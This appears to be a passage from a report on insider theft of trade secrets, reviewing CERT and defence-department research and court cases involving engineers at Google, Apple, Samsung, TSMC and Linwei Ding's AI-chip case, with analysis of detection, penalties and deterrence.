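When employees do need a file, a company has to control how they can send or carry it out. In the 50 thefts that Hanley and colleagues reviewed, 30% of insiders used their work email, 30% used removable media such as USB drives, and 28% connected to the network remotely. Some emailed documents from a work account to their new boss at a competitor. Blocking one channel may not be enough, since 47% of the thefts by email also involved another method. The researchers had picked cases that were likely to leave technical traces, so they probably undercounted people who took paper documents.

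### How many thefts happen just before departure

Many insiders steal shortly before they leave, so a company might save effort by checking departing employees' computer logs closely. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tried to calculate how many thefts such a review could find.

The researchers started with all 93 intellectual property thefts then in the database. They needed cases in which the insider stole before leaving and the company discovered the theft after the departure. They dropped 45 cases that did not follow this order or whose order was unknown, and another 22 that lacked exact dates, which left 26. For each one, they counted the days between the last known theft and the insider's departure.

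Next, they used software to find a mathematical curve that matched the 26 intervals. Of the five types it tried, the best was a *geometric distribution*, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely every day. Here the wait runs backwards from the departure date, and on each day there is a chance p of reaching the last theft. (This p is unrelated to the perceived certainty of punishment.) The best match was p = 0.02049, or about 2% a day. The share of last thefts that fall within d days of departure is then:

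**1 − (1 − p)ᵈ**

For a 60-day review, this is 1 − 0.97951⁶⁰, or about 71%.

| Days of logs reviewed before departure | Share of last thefts within that period |
|---|---|
| 21 | 35% |
| 30 | 46% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 130 | 93% |

The researchers then generated 1,000 artificial data sets from the curve. On average, 70% of last thefts in these sets fell within 60 days, and they give this figure as their main result. The simulation could not make up for the shortage of real cases, because any error in the curve carries over into the artificial data.

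There is good reason to think the curve is wrong. A chi-square test, which measures how far data depart from a theoretical curve, gave a p-value of 0.017, meaning that a mismatch at least this large would occur only 1.7% of the time if the geometric distribution were correct. Moore and colleagues reported this but still used the curve, arguing that it was a better guide than so few raw data points. They also believe it errs on the side of caution by suggesting a longer review than companies need. The earlier study of 48 cases offers some support for this, since 56% of those insiders stole within a month of leaving, compared with 46% on the curve.

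Even a perfect fit would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 18 of 26 thefts fell within the 60 days, the observed share would be 69%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 84%. The data support the claim that most thefts of this kind happen in the last two months, but not a figure as precise as 70%.

The figure also applies only to thefts with this order of events, which at most 48 of the 93 cases were known to have. It is the share of those thefts that reviewers would have a chance to see, and reviewers would still have to distinguish them from ordinary work.

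The researchers assume that the company knows an employee is leaving and that most of the harm comes after the departure. But the car engineer resigned two weeks after starting the new job abroad, and by then a review could only have shown what was already gone. The assumption about harm is reasonable for chip designs but fails for model weights, which a buyer can use at once.

A company that tells employees it will check their activity from their last 60 days on the job may also deter some of them when they are most tempted. But a patient thief who knows the rule can copy the files before that period begins.

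### Long-running theft from the defence department

Some insiders steal for years without leaving. The US defence department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied spies and leakers since the 1980s. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) analysed 83 people who took material from the department without permission, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017. Like CERT, the researchers relied on public records and could include only offenders who had been caught.

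The researchers could date the start of the thefts for 79 people. Only 32 were arrested within two years of starting, and 11 kept stealing for more than ten. A review of the last 60 days before departure would have come far too late for most of them. Thieves who go years without getting caught may also conclude that the risk is low, which would weaken any deterrent effect the penalties had at first.

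Money was a motive for 40 of the 83, compared with 25 for ideology and 13 each for revenge and career. The researchers found little sign of debt, so they attribute the financial motive mainly to greed. The contrast with CERT's thieves makes sense because an engineer can use a stolen chip design in a new job, while a soldier with secret documents usually needs a buyer.

Most of the offenders were not planted by a foreign power. Only nine had sought a particular job in order to steal, and 47 volunteered their services, while 24 were recruited. Background checks before hiring could therefore have stopped few of them. They also did not need to break into anything. Among the 23 people for whom the researchers knew both the highest clearance they ever held and the classification of what they took, none took material above that clearance.

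The insiders' methods were often simple. Of the 45 whose methods are known, 17 carried material out in a bag or other container, seven hid it on their bodies and ten used email or fax. Ten others memorised information and carried nothing out. Limits on copying cannot stop an insider from memorising algorithmic insights, but model weights are too large to memorise.

Colleagues and acquaintances noticed something worrying about 32 of the 83 before their arrest, and in 23 of those cases someone reported it. In the CERT cases where Moore and colleagues knew who had discovered the theft of intellectual property, it was a non-technical employee 72% of the time. An insider who worries only about monitoring software may therefore underestimate the risk of getting caught.

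### The missing system administrators

System administrators can often open almost any file on the computers they run. Yet according to InformIT, CERT had no case of one stealing intellectual property when its staff wrote their book, although a few cases involved other IT staff.

System administrators seldom steal secrets, perhaps because they have little use for them. Most of the thieves in CERT's cases took material that would help them in a new job in the same field. A chemist can offer a formula to a rival laboratory, but an administrator's next employer mainly wants someone who can run its computers.

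The book acknowledges that administrators may be stealing secrets without getting caught. They know what the company monitors, and some can alter the logs. CERT's other cases show that people with this kind of access do commit crimes. Hanley and colleagues note that insiders who sabotage computer systems frequently have privileged access to several essential ones. Sabotage is hard to miss because something stops working, but theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place.

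CERT had about 90 cases of intellectual property theft at the time, too few to decide between these explanations. If administrators were responsible for 1% of detected thefts, there would be a 40% chance of finding none among 90 cases. Even at 3%, the chance would be about 6%.

An AI company has particular reason not to rely on the reassuring explanation, because an administrator could use or sell a model's weights without understanding how the model works. The company could at least make such a theft easier to detect by storing its access logs where administrators cannot change them.

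## Court records: engineers who took chip and self-driving secrets

Court papers give details that a case database leaves out, such as the hour when an engineer copied a file and how long the employer took to notice. The recent cases with the fullest public records involve self-driving cars at Google and Apple, and chips at Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia and Apple. Two of the Apple engineers, Weibao Wang and Jizhong Chen, had not stood trial at the point where this report's account of their cases ends. Wang fled and Chen pleaded not guilty, so the accounts of what they did are allegations.

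### Anthony Levandowski, from Google to Uber

Anthony Levandowski worked on Google's self-driving-car project, which became Waymo, from 2009 and was one of its leaders. He left in January 2016 and started Otto, a self-driving-truck company that Uber bought that August for $680 million, according to Fortune (2017). As he prepared to leave Google, he downloaded thousands of project files to his personal laptop. He later admitted this in a plea agreement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Google kept many of the files on a password-protected server, but Levandowski had the password for his job.

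Waymo sued Uber in 2017. That May, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Levandowski had resigned without notice "under highly suspicious circumstances" (*Uber Waymo Preliminary Injunction*, 2017). Levandowski still had more than 14,000 Waymo files 16 months after leaving. Alsup ordered Uber to stop him from using the files and to return them by the end of the month. According to Courthouse News, Alsup also wrote that the harm from any misuse "cannot be unwound after the fact".

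The criminal case grew out of the civil one. Alsup took the unusual step of recommending that the Justice Department investigate, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. A grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts in August 2019, about three and a half years after he left Google (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*, 2019). He pleaded guilty to one count, for taking a weekly update on the project's progress. In August 2020, Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution.

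Levandowski's plea agreement put the loss at no more than $1.5 million, for an advisory sentencing range of 24 to 30 months, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2020). Uber had settled the civil case with shares worth about $245 million, according to Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski*. The two sums measure different things, since the settlement ended a whole lawsuit, including patent claims, and the plea covered a single document. But a plea bargain over one document can make a very large theft look moderate at sentencing.

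At the sentencing hearing, Levandowski's lawyers proposed a year of home confinement and 12 speeches to aspiring engineers. They argued that prosecutors had no evidence that Uber or Otto had used the secrets. Alsup accepted that much of the material was probably of little relevance to Uber's design, but compared having it to having a rival team's game plan. He was concerned about future engineers with start-ups in mind, who might never get caught. If the worst they had to fear was home confinement, "most of those people will take that risk", he said, according to Courthouse News. Becker's model supports this reasoning.

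Levandowski never served the sentence. Alsup had let him stay out of prison until the Covid-19 pandemic eased, and President Trump pardoned him on 20 January 2021. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) lists the investor Peter Thiel among the pardon's supporters. It also quotes Alsup's description of Levandowski as a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer", from the hearing at which Alsup had insisted on prison. The pardon weakens Alsup's warning most for the people he had in mind, successful founders with influential friends, since an ordinary engineer has little reason to expect one.

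The civil penalties were much larger. A court ordered Levandowski to pay Google $179 million in a contract dispute, and he filed for bankruptcy. Another engineer might well fear bankruptcy more than 18 months in prison. Waymo could also pursue Uber, the company that stood to benefit, because Uber was in the same city as the court. An owner can seldom pursue a company in China that has received its files.

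### Three engineers on Apple's car project

Xiaolang Zhang designed circuit boards for Apple's self-driving-car project. In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Proudfoot (2018) traced the theft almost hour by hour. Zhang took paternity leave in April 2018 and travelled to China. On the evening of Saturday 28 April, still on leave, he entered the project's laboratories and left within an hour carrying a keyboard, some cables and a large box. That weekend he generated 3,390 log entries in one confidential database. He had generated 1,484 in the nine months to the end of March, so his daily activity that weekend was about 300 times his usual rate. He then used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer, to copy data to his wife's laptop.

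Zhang resigned on Monday, telling his supervisor that he was moving to China to be near his sick mother. Later in the conversation, he said he would be joining XMotors, the Chinese car start-up also known as Xpeng. The supervisor found him evasive and called the security team, which immediately took his work devices and cut off his access. Staff began checking his logs and the camera footage the next day.

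When Apple interviewed Zhang on 2 May, he denied having been on campus, then admitted it after being told that Apple knew. He went home and returned in less than an hour with the laptop, a server and two circuit boards. One folder on the laptop held about 40 gigabytes of data. Apple therefore had the copy it knew about within three days of the first transfer.

Apple carefully restricted who could read these files. An employee needed a sponsor, a business reason and a secure connection even to learn about the project, and most needed separate approval to use the databases. Zhang met every condition because his job required the files. Once he had access, nothing stopped him from sending them to a private laptop. Apple's policy also barred what he did while on leave, but his badge and network account still worked. If the company had suspended both until his return, he could not have copied the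 files that weekend, though he might have done so before his leave began.

FBI agents searched Zhang's home on 27 June. On 7 July they learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to China, and they arrested him at San Jose airport after he passed through security. A grand jury indicted him five days later over one file, a 25-page set of circuit-board drawings, and a judge released him on a $300,000 bond with GPS monitoring, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018).

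Zhang pleaded guilty in August 2022 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Criminal Minutes*, 2022). In February 2024, almost six years after the theft, he received 120 days in prison and had to pay $146,984 in restitution. The judge reduced the sentence under a guideline that rewards defendants for substantial help to the authorities (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Criminal Minutes*, 2024). Prosecutors had asked for a year (MacDailyNews, *Former Apple engineer who stole Project Titan trade secrets sentenced*, 2024). Zhang also forfeited confidential papers belonging to two chip companies, TSMC and Marvell, so he may have kept documents from companies other than Apple. Xpeng said it had no connection with the case (BNN Bloomberg, 2022).

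Wang, a software engineer on the same project, left Apple two weeks before Zhang and was more discreet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023), he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company in November 2017. He waited more than four months before giving notice and did not tell Apple where he was going. Apple let him work until 16 April 2018. Prosecutors date four of the six alleged thefts to between 14 and 18 April, and a fifth only to April.

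Apple could probably have blocked most of those five by cutting off Wang's access when he gave notice on 3 April, as it did with Zhang. But this precaution doesn't stop people who have already copied what they want. Zhang copied his files before he resigned, and prosecutors say Wang stole the project's entire source code in August 2016, long before he left.

Apple noticed Wang's downloads when it reviewed its logs in May. Agents searched his home on 27 June, the same day they searched Zhang's. Wang told them he had no plans to travel, but at 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and he left just before midnight. The searches had warned both men that they were under investigation, but Zhang waited ten days before trying to leave. Neither the complaint nor the indictment explains why agents caught Zhang but not Wang.

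The FBI seized Wang's computer and hard drive, which held the source code. But he had left Apple ten weeks earlier, which gave him ample time to make other copies, and he had opened most of the files while working for his new employer. The grand jury indicted him in April 2023, nearly five years after he fled.

Jizhong Chen joined the project around July 2018, the month Zhang was arrested. On 11 January 2019, a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens in a secure work area, Bloomberg reported. Prosecutors said he admitted taking the photographs and backing up some 2,000 files to his own hard drive. Chen had applied for a job with a Chinese self-driving company and told Apple he was going to China to see his sick father. Agents arrested him the day before his flight, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019).

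That December, Apple told the court it had "deep concerns" that Zhang and Chen would flee, according to MacDailyNews. Zhang stayed and served his sentence. Chen's case was still pending in February 2024, five years after his arrest (NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024)).

If the allegations against Chen are true, Zhang's arrest did not deter him, though it was a clear warning. The FBI had arrested Zhang, an engineer on the same project, at an airport on his way to the same country only six months earlier. But based on Apel's review of the research, some other employees with access to the project's databases may have dropped similar plans after reading about Zhang.

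### Samsung's memory chips

The South Korean prosecutions concern DRAM, the memory that holds the data a computer is using. Making it takes hundreds of steps, and a manufacturer can spend years finding the right settings for each one. *Top China memory firm wanted to use stolen Samsung secrets* (Farooqui, 2026) reports that Samsung needed five years to develop its 18-nanometre generation. Prosecutors say that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese manufacturer, shortened its own development by recruiting Samsung's staff.

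Kim, a former senior manager at Samsung, was sentenced in February 2025 to seven years in prison and fined 200 million won (about $139,000) for leaking the company's 18-nanometre DRAM technology to CXMT, according to DigiTimes' *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. Korean courts usually release only defendants' surnames. Prosecutors had indicted him in January 2024. Investigators found that people inside Samsung had helped him obtain the data, DigiTimes reported.

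Jeon, a former Samsung researcher, was sentenced to seven years in prison in April 2026 (Reuters, *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026). He had passed on more than 600 manufacturing steps (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*). The Chinese firm CXMT paid him 2.9 billion won, or about $2 million, over six years, partly in stock options (Wccftech, *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison*).

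The earlier example also used a gain of $2 million, but gave the engineer only a 50% chance of receiving it. An employer that pays as the work proceeds removes much of that doubt. If the money is certain and punishment would cost $3 million, the threat deters only an engineer who thinks the chance of punishment is above two thirds. According to an estimate in SamMobile (2025), the leaks cost Samsung around 5 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), roughly 1,700 times what Jeon received.

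CXMT was making the new generation of chips by 2023, and in 2024 Korean authorities began the investigation that SamMobile describes. By then, recovering a laptop would not have restored Samsung's lead. In December 2025, prosecutors indicted ten people, including members of CXMT's development team, and held five of them in custody. PC Gamer's *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment* reports that the court that sentenced Jeon gave weight to the damage to the country as well as to the company, and it dates his indictment to May 2025.

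### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

In the Taiwanese case, Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC chipmaking machines. From 2023 to 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential details of TSMC's most advanced processes to help Tokyo Electron win more orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The court found that he did it "in pursuit of his personal job performance" (Channels Television's *Taiwan Jails Ex-TSMC Engineer In Trade Secrets Case* (2026)).

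At one meeting in August 2023, in a visitors' room at TSMC's headquarters, TSMC engineer Wu Ping-chun opened a file of 2-nanometre secrets on his work laptop, according to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft*. Blocking USB drives and personal email would not have prevented this, because an outsider can read or photograph a screen.

TSMC's internal monitoring eventually flagged "abnormal access" to confidential files, and the company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, TVBS News reported. Investigators conducted searches later that month, and prosecutors brought charges in August (Al Jazeera's *Taiwan court hands down jail terms in TSMC trade secrets case*). In April 2026, the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years and another employee, Chen Wei-chieh, to six. Wu got three years and a fellow engineer, Ko Yi-ping, two, according to the Taipei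 Times (2026). Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last of these engineers' appeals on 30 July 2026, less than 13 months after TSMC's complaint.

Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak* reports that prosecutors had sought a 14-year sentence for Chen Li-ming. They could seek such a long sentence because Taiwan's government lists chip manufacturing below 14 nanometres as a "national core key technology", which the National Security Act protects. The court relied on the risk that the secrets would leak abroad. Tokyo Electron has said it found no evidence that any of them reached third parties.

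The court also punished the company that received the secrets. Tokyo Electron's subsidiary must pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million, about $4.6 million in total. Investigators had found TSMC's material still in the subsidiary's cloud storage. One of the subsidiary's employees received a suspended sentence for destroying evidence and was appealing in July 2026. If someone deletes files during an investigation, the owner may never learn how many copies existed or who saw them.

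### Penalties and speed

The times in the table run from the main known theft, or from the August 2023 meeting in Chen Li-ming's case.

| Engineer and victim | Beneficiary | How the theft came to light | Theft to charge | Charge to sentence | Sentence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski, Google | Himself and Uber | Waymo's lawsuit against Uber | About 3½ years | 1 year | 18 months, then a pardon | Judge ordered the files' return 16 months after he left |
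| Zhang, Apple | Planned to join Xpeng | Supervisor's suspicion, then logs | 10 weeks | 5 years 7 months | 120 days | Apple had the laptop within days |
| Wang, Apple (alleged) | US arm of a Chinese car company | Log review after he left | 5 years | No trial: he fled | None | FBI seized copies after 10 weeks |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple (alleged) | Sought a job at a Chinese car company | A colleague saw him taking photographs | Under 3 weeks | Pending after 5 years | None by February 2024 | Investigators found files on his hard drive |
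| Kim, Samsung | CXMT | Criminal investigation | Unclear | 13 months | 7 years | Data reached CXMT |
| Jeon, Samsung | CXMT | Criminal investigation | More than a year | 11 months | 7 years | CXMT was making the chips by 2023 |
| Chen Li-ming, TSMC | Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary | TSMC's monitoring | 2 years | 8 months | 10 years | Material was still in the subsidiary's cloud storage |

The main offenders in Asia received seven to ten years, while Levandowski received 18 months and Zhang received four months. Both American sentences were far below the statutory maximum, as was Linwei Ding's in the Google AI case.

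The statutes explain part of the difference. South Korea and Taiwan have special laws for technologies that the state considers vital, and courts there imposed long sentences for helping a private employer. Helping a private employer is not enough for a conviction under the nearest American offence, economic espionage, and prosecutors charged none of the four engineers from Google's and Apple's car projects with that offence.

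The cases also differ in ways that would matter to any judge. Zhang pleaded guilty, helped the authorities and returned the laptop within days, whereas CXMT went on to make chips with Samsung's methods. Minor defendants in the TSMC case received two or three years, not much longer than Levandowski's sentence. All seven cases made international news, so they are a poor guide to the typical sentence for this kind of theft in any of the three countries.

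The Asian courts took 8 to 13 months from charge to sentence. In the United States, Levandowski's case took a year, but Zhang's took more than five and a half years, perhaps partly because prosecutors often postpone sentencing while a defendant is still helping them. For Levandowski, Wang and Chen Li-ming, most of the delay came before anyone was charged. A faster court can do little about a theft that the owner or the police discover after two years.

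### Where the protection failed

The engineers used ordinary means: a laptop, AirDrop, a hard drive, a camera and a screen in a meeting room. None of them had to break into a computer. Most of the thefts were connected with a new job, as in CERT's case database, and the engineers took material from their own field.

**Access.** A shorter access list would not have kept the files from Levandowski, who helped lead his project, or from Zhang, whom Apple classed as a core employee. But giving Wang only the files he needed might have made the theft much smaller. He worked on software for labelling objects on the road, yet prosecutors say he had broad access to the databases and ended up with the code for the whole project.

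Access limits hindered Chen Li-ming and made his theft easier to discover, though they did not prevent it. He had left TSMC and could no longer open its files, so he had to persuade people who could. Any of them might have refused or reported him, and TSMC's monitoring picked up the unusual activity that resulted.

**Monitoring.** Apple's systems recorded Zhang's downloads as they happened, but nobody looked at the records until he had resigned and aroused suspicion. By then the files were on his wife's laptop. An automatic alert could have caught a 300-fold jump in activity by an employee on leave, but it would have been less useful against someone who copied a few files a week. TSMC's monitoring did raise an alarm, but almost two years after the meeting with Wu.

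In one of these cases, a colleague who noticed a camera helped expose the theft, and non-technical staff exposed many of the thieves in CERT's database. Encouraging such reports costs a company little, and less than the other forms of monitoring in these cases. However, colleagues may also report innocent people, and engineers of Chinese origin could bear most of the suspicion after cases like Apple's.

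Zhang and Wang left the same Apple project in the same month. Apple cut off Zhang's access the day he named his new employer, but it let Wang, who didn't name his, work out his notice. A rule that depends on what departing employees choose to disclose works least well against those with something to hide. Apple would have done better to check the logs of everyone leaving the project, whatever they said about their plans.

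Stopping Zhang at the airport made it possible to punish him but did little to protect Apple's secrets, because Apple already had the laptop. Wang escaped punishment even though agents had seized his devices. A border arrest protects a secret only if the traveller is carrying the only copy, and anyone with an internet connection can send a copy ahead, so these arrests are useful mainly as a deterrent.

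### How many thefts did the threat of prison prevent?

These prosecutions cannot answer that question any more than CERT's database can. Suppose that T engineers are tempted to steal from a project, that the threat of punishment deters a share D of them, and that a share r of the thefts that do take place leads to charges. The number of people charged is then:

**T × (1 − D) × r**

Prosecutors charged three engineers over thefts from Apple's car project. Very different circumstances could have produced that number:

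- Six engineers were tempted, the threat deterred none of them, and half of the thefts led to charges.
- Sixty were tempted, the threat deterred 54, and half of the remaining six thefts led to charges.
- Sixty were tempted, the threat deterred none, and 5% of the thefts led to charges.

The court files would look the same in all three scenarios, even though the law prevented 54 thefts in the second and none in the third, where 57 thieves got away.

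Comparing countries does not show whether long sentences deter theft. Chen Li-ming's ten-year sentence and Jeon's seven-year sentence came after their thefts, so they could not have influenced those thefts. Kim was sentenced in February 2025, when Chen Li-ming's scheme in Taiwan was already well under way. To measure deterrence, a researcher would need to know how many engineers stole secrets before and after the penalties rose, including those who were never caught.

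The cases are better evidence about controls, because court records often show how the files got out and what might have prevented it. Even this evidence is slightly biased in favour of controls. In hindsight, Apple should clearly have suspended Zhang's account during his leave, but it is harder to know what he would have tried if it had.

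## Court records: engineers who took AI secrets

Linwei Ding's prosecution left a detailed public record of how an engineer took AI secrets, because a jury saw his messages, his computer logs and Google's account of how it failed to detect him. Ding worked on the systems that join thousands of AI chips into a supercomputer. Less is public about the other cases. The claims against Xuechen Li come from his former employer, Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued him.

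### Ding's two jobs

Ding moved from China to California at 23, worked for two chip companies and joined Google in 2019. The Wire China reports that he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. From 2021 to early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little result. One of them thought he had too little experience developing graphics chips.

In spring 2022, the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. The two men spoke in May. On 21 May, Ding uploaded 129 files of Google material to his personal cloud account. He uploaded more in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600. Prosecutors counted 55 of these as trade secrets. Rongshu offered him the job in June at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted it while staying at Google.

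That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's programmers about Google's internal document library, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents, but not a person's knowledge after leaving the job. He was roughly right about general know-how but wrong about memorised secrets. His answer also makes it hard to believe he thought he could keep the documents.

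After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ding and Yuan planned a business that would link large numbers of AI chips and set out to raise $5 million to $8 million. They met with three large investment firms in April 2023. One wanted more detail on how the system would work, and none invested. Bloomberg Government reported that prosecutors told the jury Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical detail. By the end of that spring he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

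Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan. MiraclePlus, a Chinese incubator that invests in start-ups and coaches their founders, accepted him in August. Prosecutors said he tricked the incubator by listing a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled, and by submitting a video in which he explained Google's technology as if it were his own.

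MiraclePlus took 7% of Zhisuan in November. At MiraclePlus's standard investment of $300,000, that stake would value Zhisuan at about $4.3 million. Later that month, while still a Google employee, Ding proposed in a slide at a Beijing presentation to replicate and upgrade the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

### How Google found out

Google's security staff first noticed a problem in early December 2023, more than 18 months after the first uploads, when they found that Ding had moved 66 files to his personal account. Some held information about Google employees, so the staff suspected he was changing jobs and planned to recruit colleagues.

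On 8 December, Google investigator Bradley Fuller questioned Ding by video. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning, and Fuller later told the jury that the room was very dark. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case.

Ding learned from the interview that Google was watching him, but he still had the files. The U.S. Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so the download came after he had signed the statement. In the economic model, a person should become less willing to steal when he learns that detection is more likely than he thought. But Ding had already committed the crime and may have worried more about losing the files.

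Google had other evidence, but nobody compared the location of Ding's badge with that of his laptop. Before flying to China, Ding had given the badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it from time to time so that he would appear to be in the office. Meanwhile, his laptop was connecting from China. The intern testified that he had not told her about his start-up, and that colleagues often swiped in for each other after Google began requiring people to return to the office.

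Someone outside Google exposed him on the night of 28 December by telling the company about the presentation in Beijing. Staff suspended his access to Google's internal network about an hour later but did not lock his laptop. The next morning he came to the office on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from the laptop. Google locked it half an hour later.

Google collected Ding's laptop on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI on the 5th. Agents broke down his door on the 6th and took his passport, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. If Google's informant had waited ten days, Ding would probably have been out of reach of US prosecutors, like Weibao Wang of Apple.

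Google's monitoring systems logged about 3 trillion data points a day about employees' activity, and software that tracked file transfers recorded six million events a day. If one in 10,000 of those events set off a false alarm, staff would have 600 false alarms to investigate every day. A member of the security team testified that the way Ding copied the documents made them harder for the software to recognise. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called the case a big failure by Google's security staff.

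Counting the files each person uploaded might have worked better than searching for sensitive content. The software could then have reported that one engineer had sent 129 documents to a personal account in a day, regardless of what they contained. Blocking uploads from work computers to personal accounts would have been simpler still, though somewhat inconvenient for everyone else. Ding could still have photographed his screen, but copying 14,000 pages that way would have been slow.

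### The two sides at trial

Ding pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors argued that he stole because he wanted a bigger career than his own knowledge could get him. The secrets covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a network card that carries data between them. Government experts testified that the documents would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

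His lawyers said he was a habitual note-taker who kept a record of his own work, and that many people in Silicon Valley plan a company while still working for another. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even part of it, from the 105 documents at issue. The defence also disputed that the documents were secrets. Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of their contents had already appeared in patents.

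On the day of the search, Ding told the FBI that he took confidential notes only for his career. The jury did not hear this statement because the judge, Vince Chhabria, excluded the interview after finding that the agents had not read Ding his rights.

On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for about three hours, the jury convicted Ding on all seven counts of trade secret theft and all seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury could have accepted much of the defence's account and still convicted him of theft, because a person can be guilty of stealing trade secrets without using them.

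The lack of evidence of a transfer is some reason to think that none took place. Investigators could see when a MiraclePlus executive opened the video that Ding had shared from his personal account, so they would probably have seen similar traces if he had shared the documents the same way. Copies made from his own computer after the December download would have been harder to trace.

Ding fits neither of CERT's profiles well. He stole alone and for a new job, like an entitled independent. He also deceived his employer for more than a year and wanted to build a company in China, like an ambitious leader. Yet if he never opened the files again, he resembles the insiders CERT studied who took material in case they needed it later.

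### Why the judge threw out the espionage verdicts

Prosecutors initially charged only four counts of theft, in a March 2024 indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They added the espionage counts in February 2025. That April, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial.

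After the verdict, Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. On 29 June he refused the main request but postponed deciding whether Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence about state-controlled organisations came from the following autumn. In November 2023, for example, Ding wrote that a state-owned company in Shanghai had offered to invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus. Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

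One prosecutor answered that a jury could find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. Another said that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime. The evidence of Ding's intentions was much stronger by then, because he had applied around that time to a government programme that recruits talented people to Shanghai. Chhabria replied that the prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

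The judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The ruling narrows the threat the espionage law poses to insiders. Someone who takes files first and looks for a state-backed partner later may face only the lesser charge, unless prosecutors can prove a second theft after the partner appears. This could change, because the Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned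 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The sentence

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. In their sentencing memorandum, summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they argued that the advisory range was zero to six months. They said Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show that Ding intended to cause any. They cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started.

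On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller, who covered the sentencing for MLex, reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000. Even $25,000 is less than 1% of what Zhisuan would be worth under MiraclePlus's standard terms.

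In January, the US attorney in San Francisco and a Google vice-president both said that the verdict sent a clear message to thieves. An engineer who followed the case until September would have received a weaker message. Ding's lawyers asked for home confinement, a penalty that Levandowski's judge had thought most would-be thieves would risk. Chhabria instead sentenced Ding to prison, but for less than Levandowski's 18 months. Ding also lost his job, spent more than two years as a defendant, and could lose his right to live in the United States.

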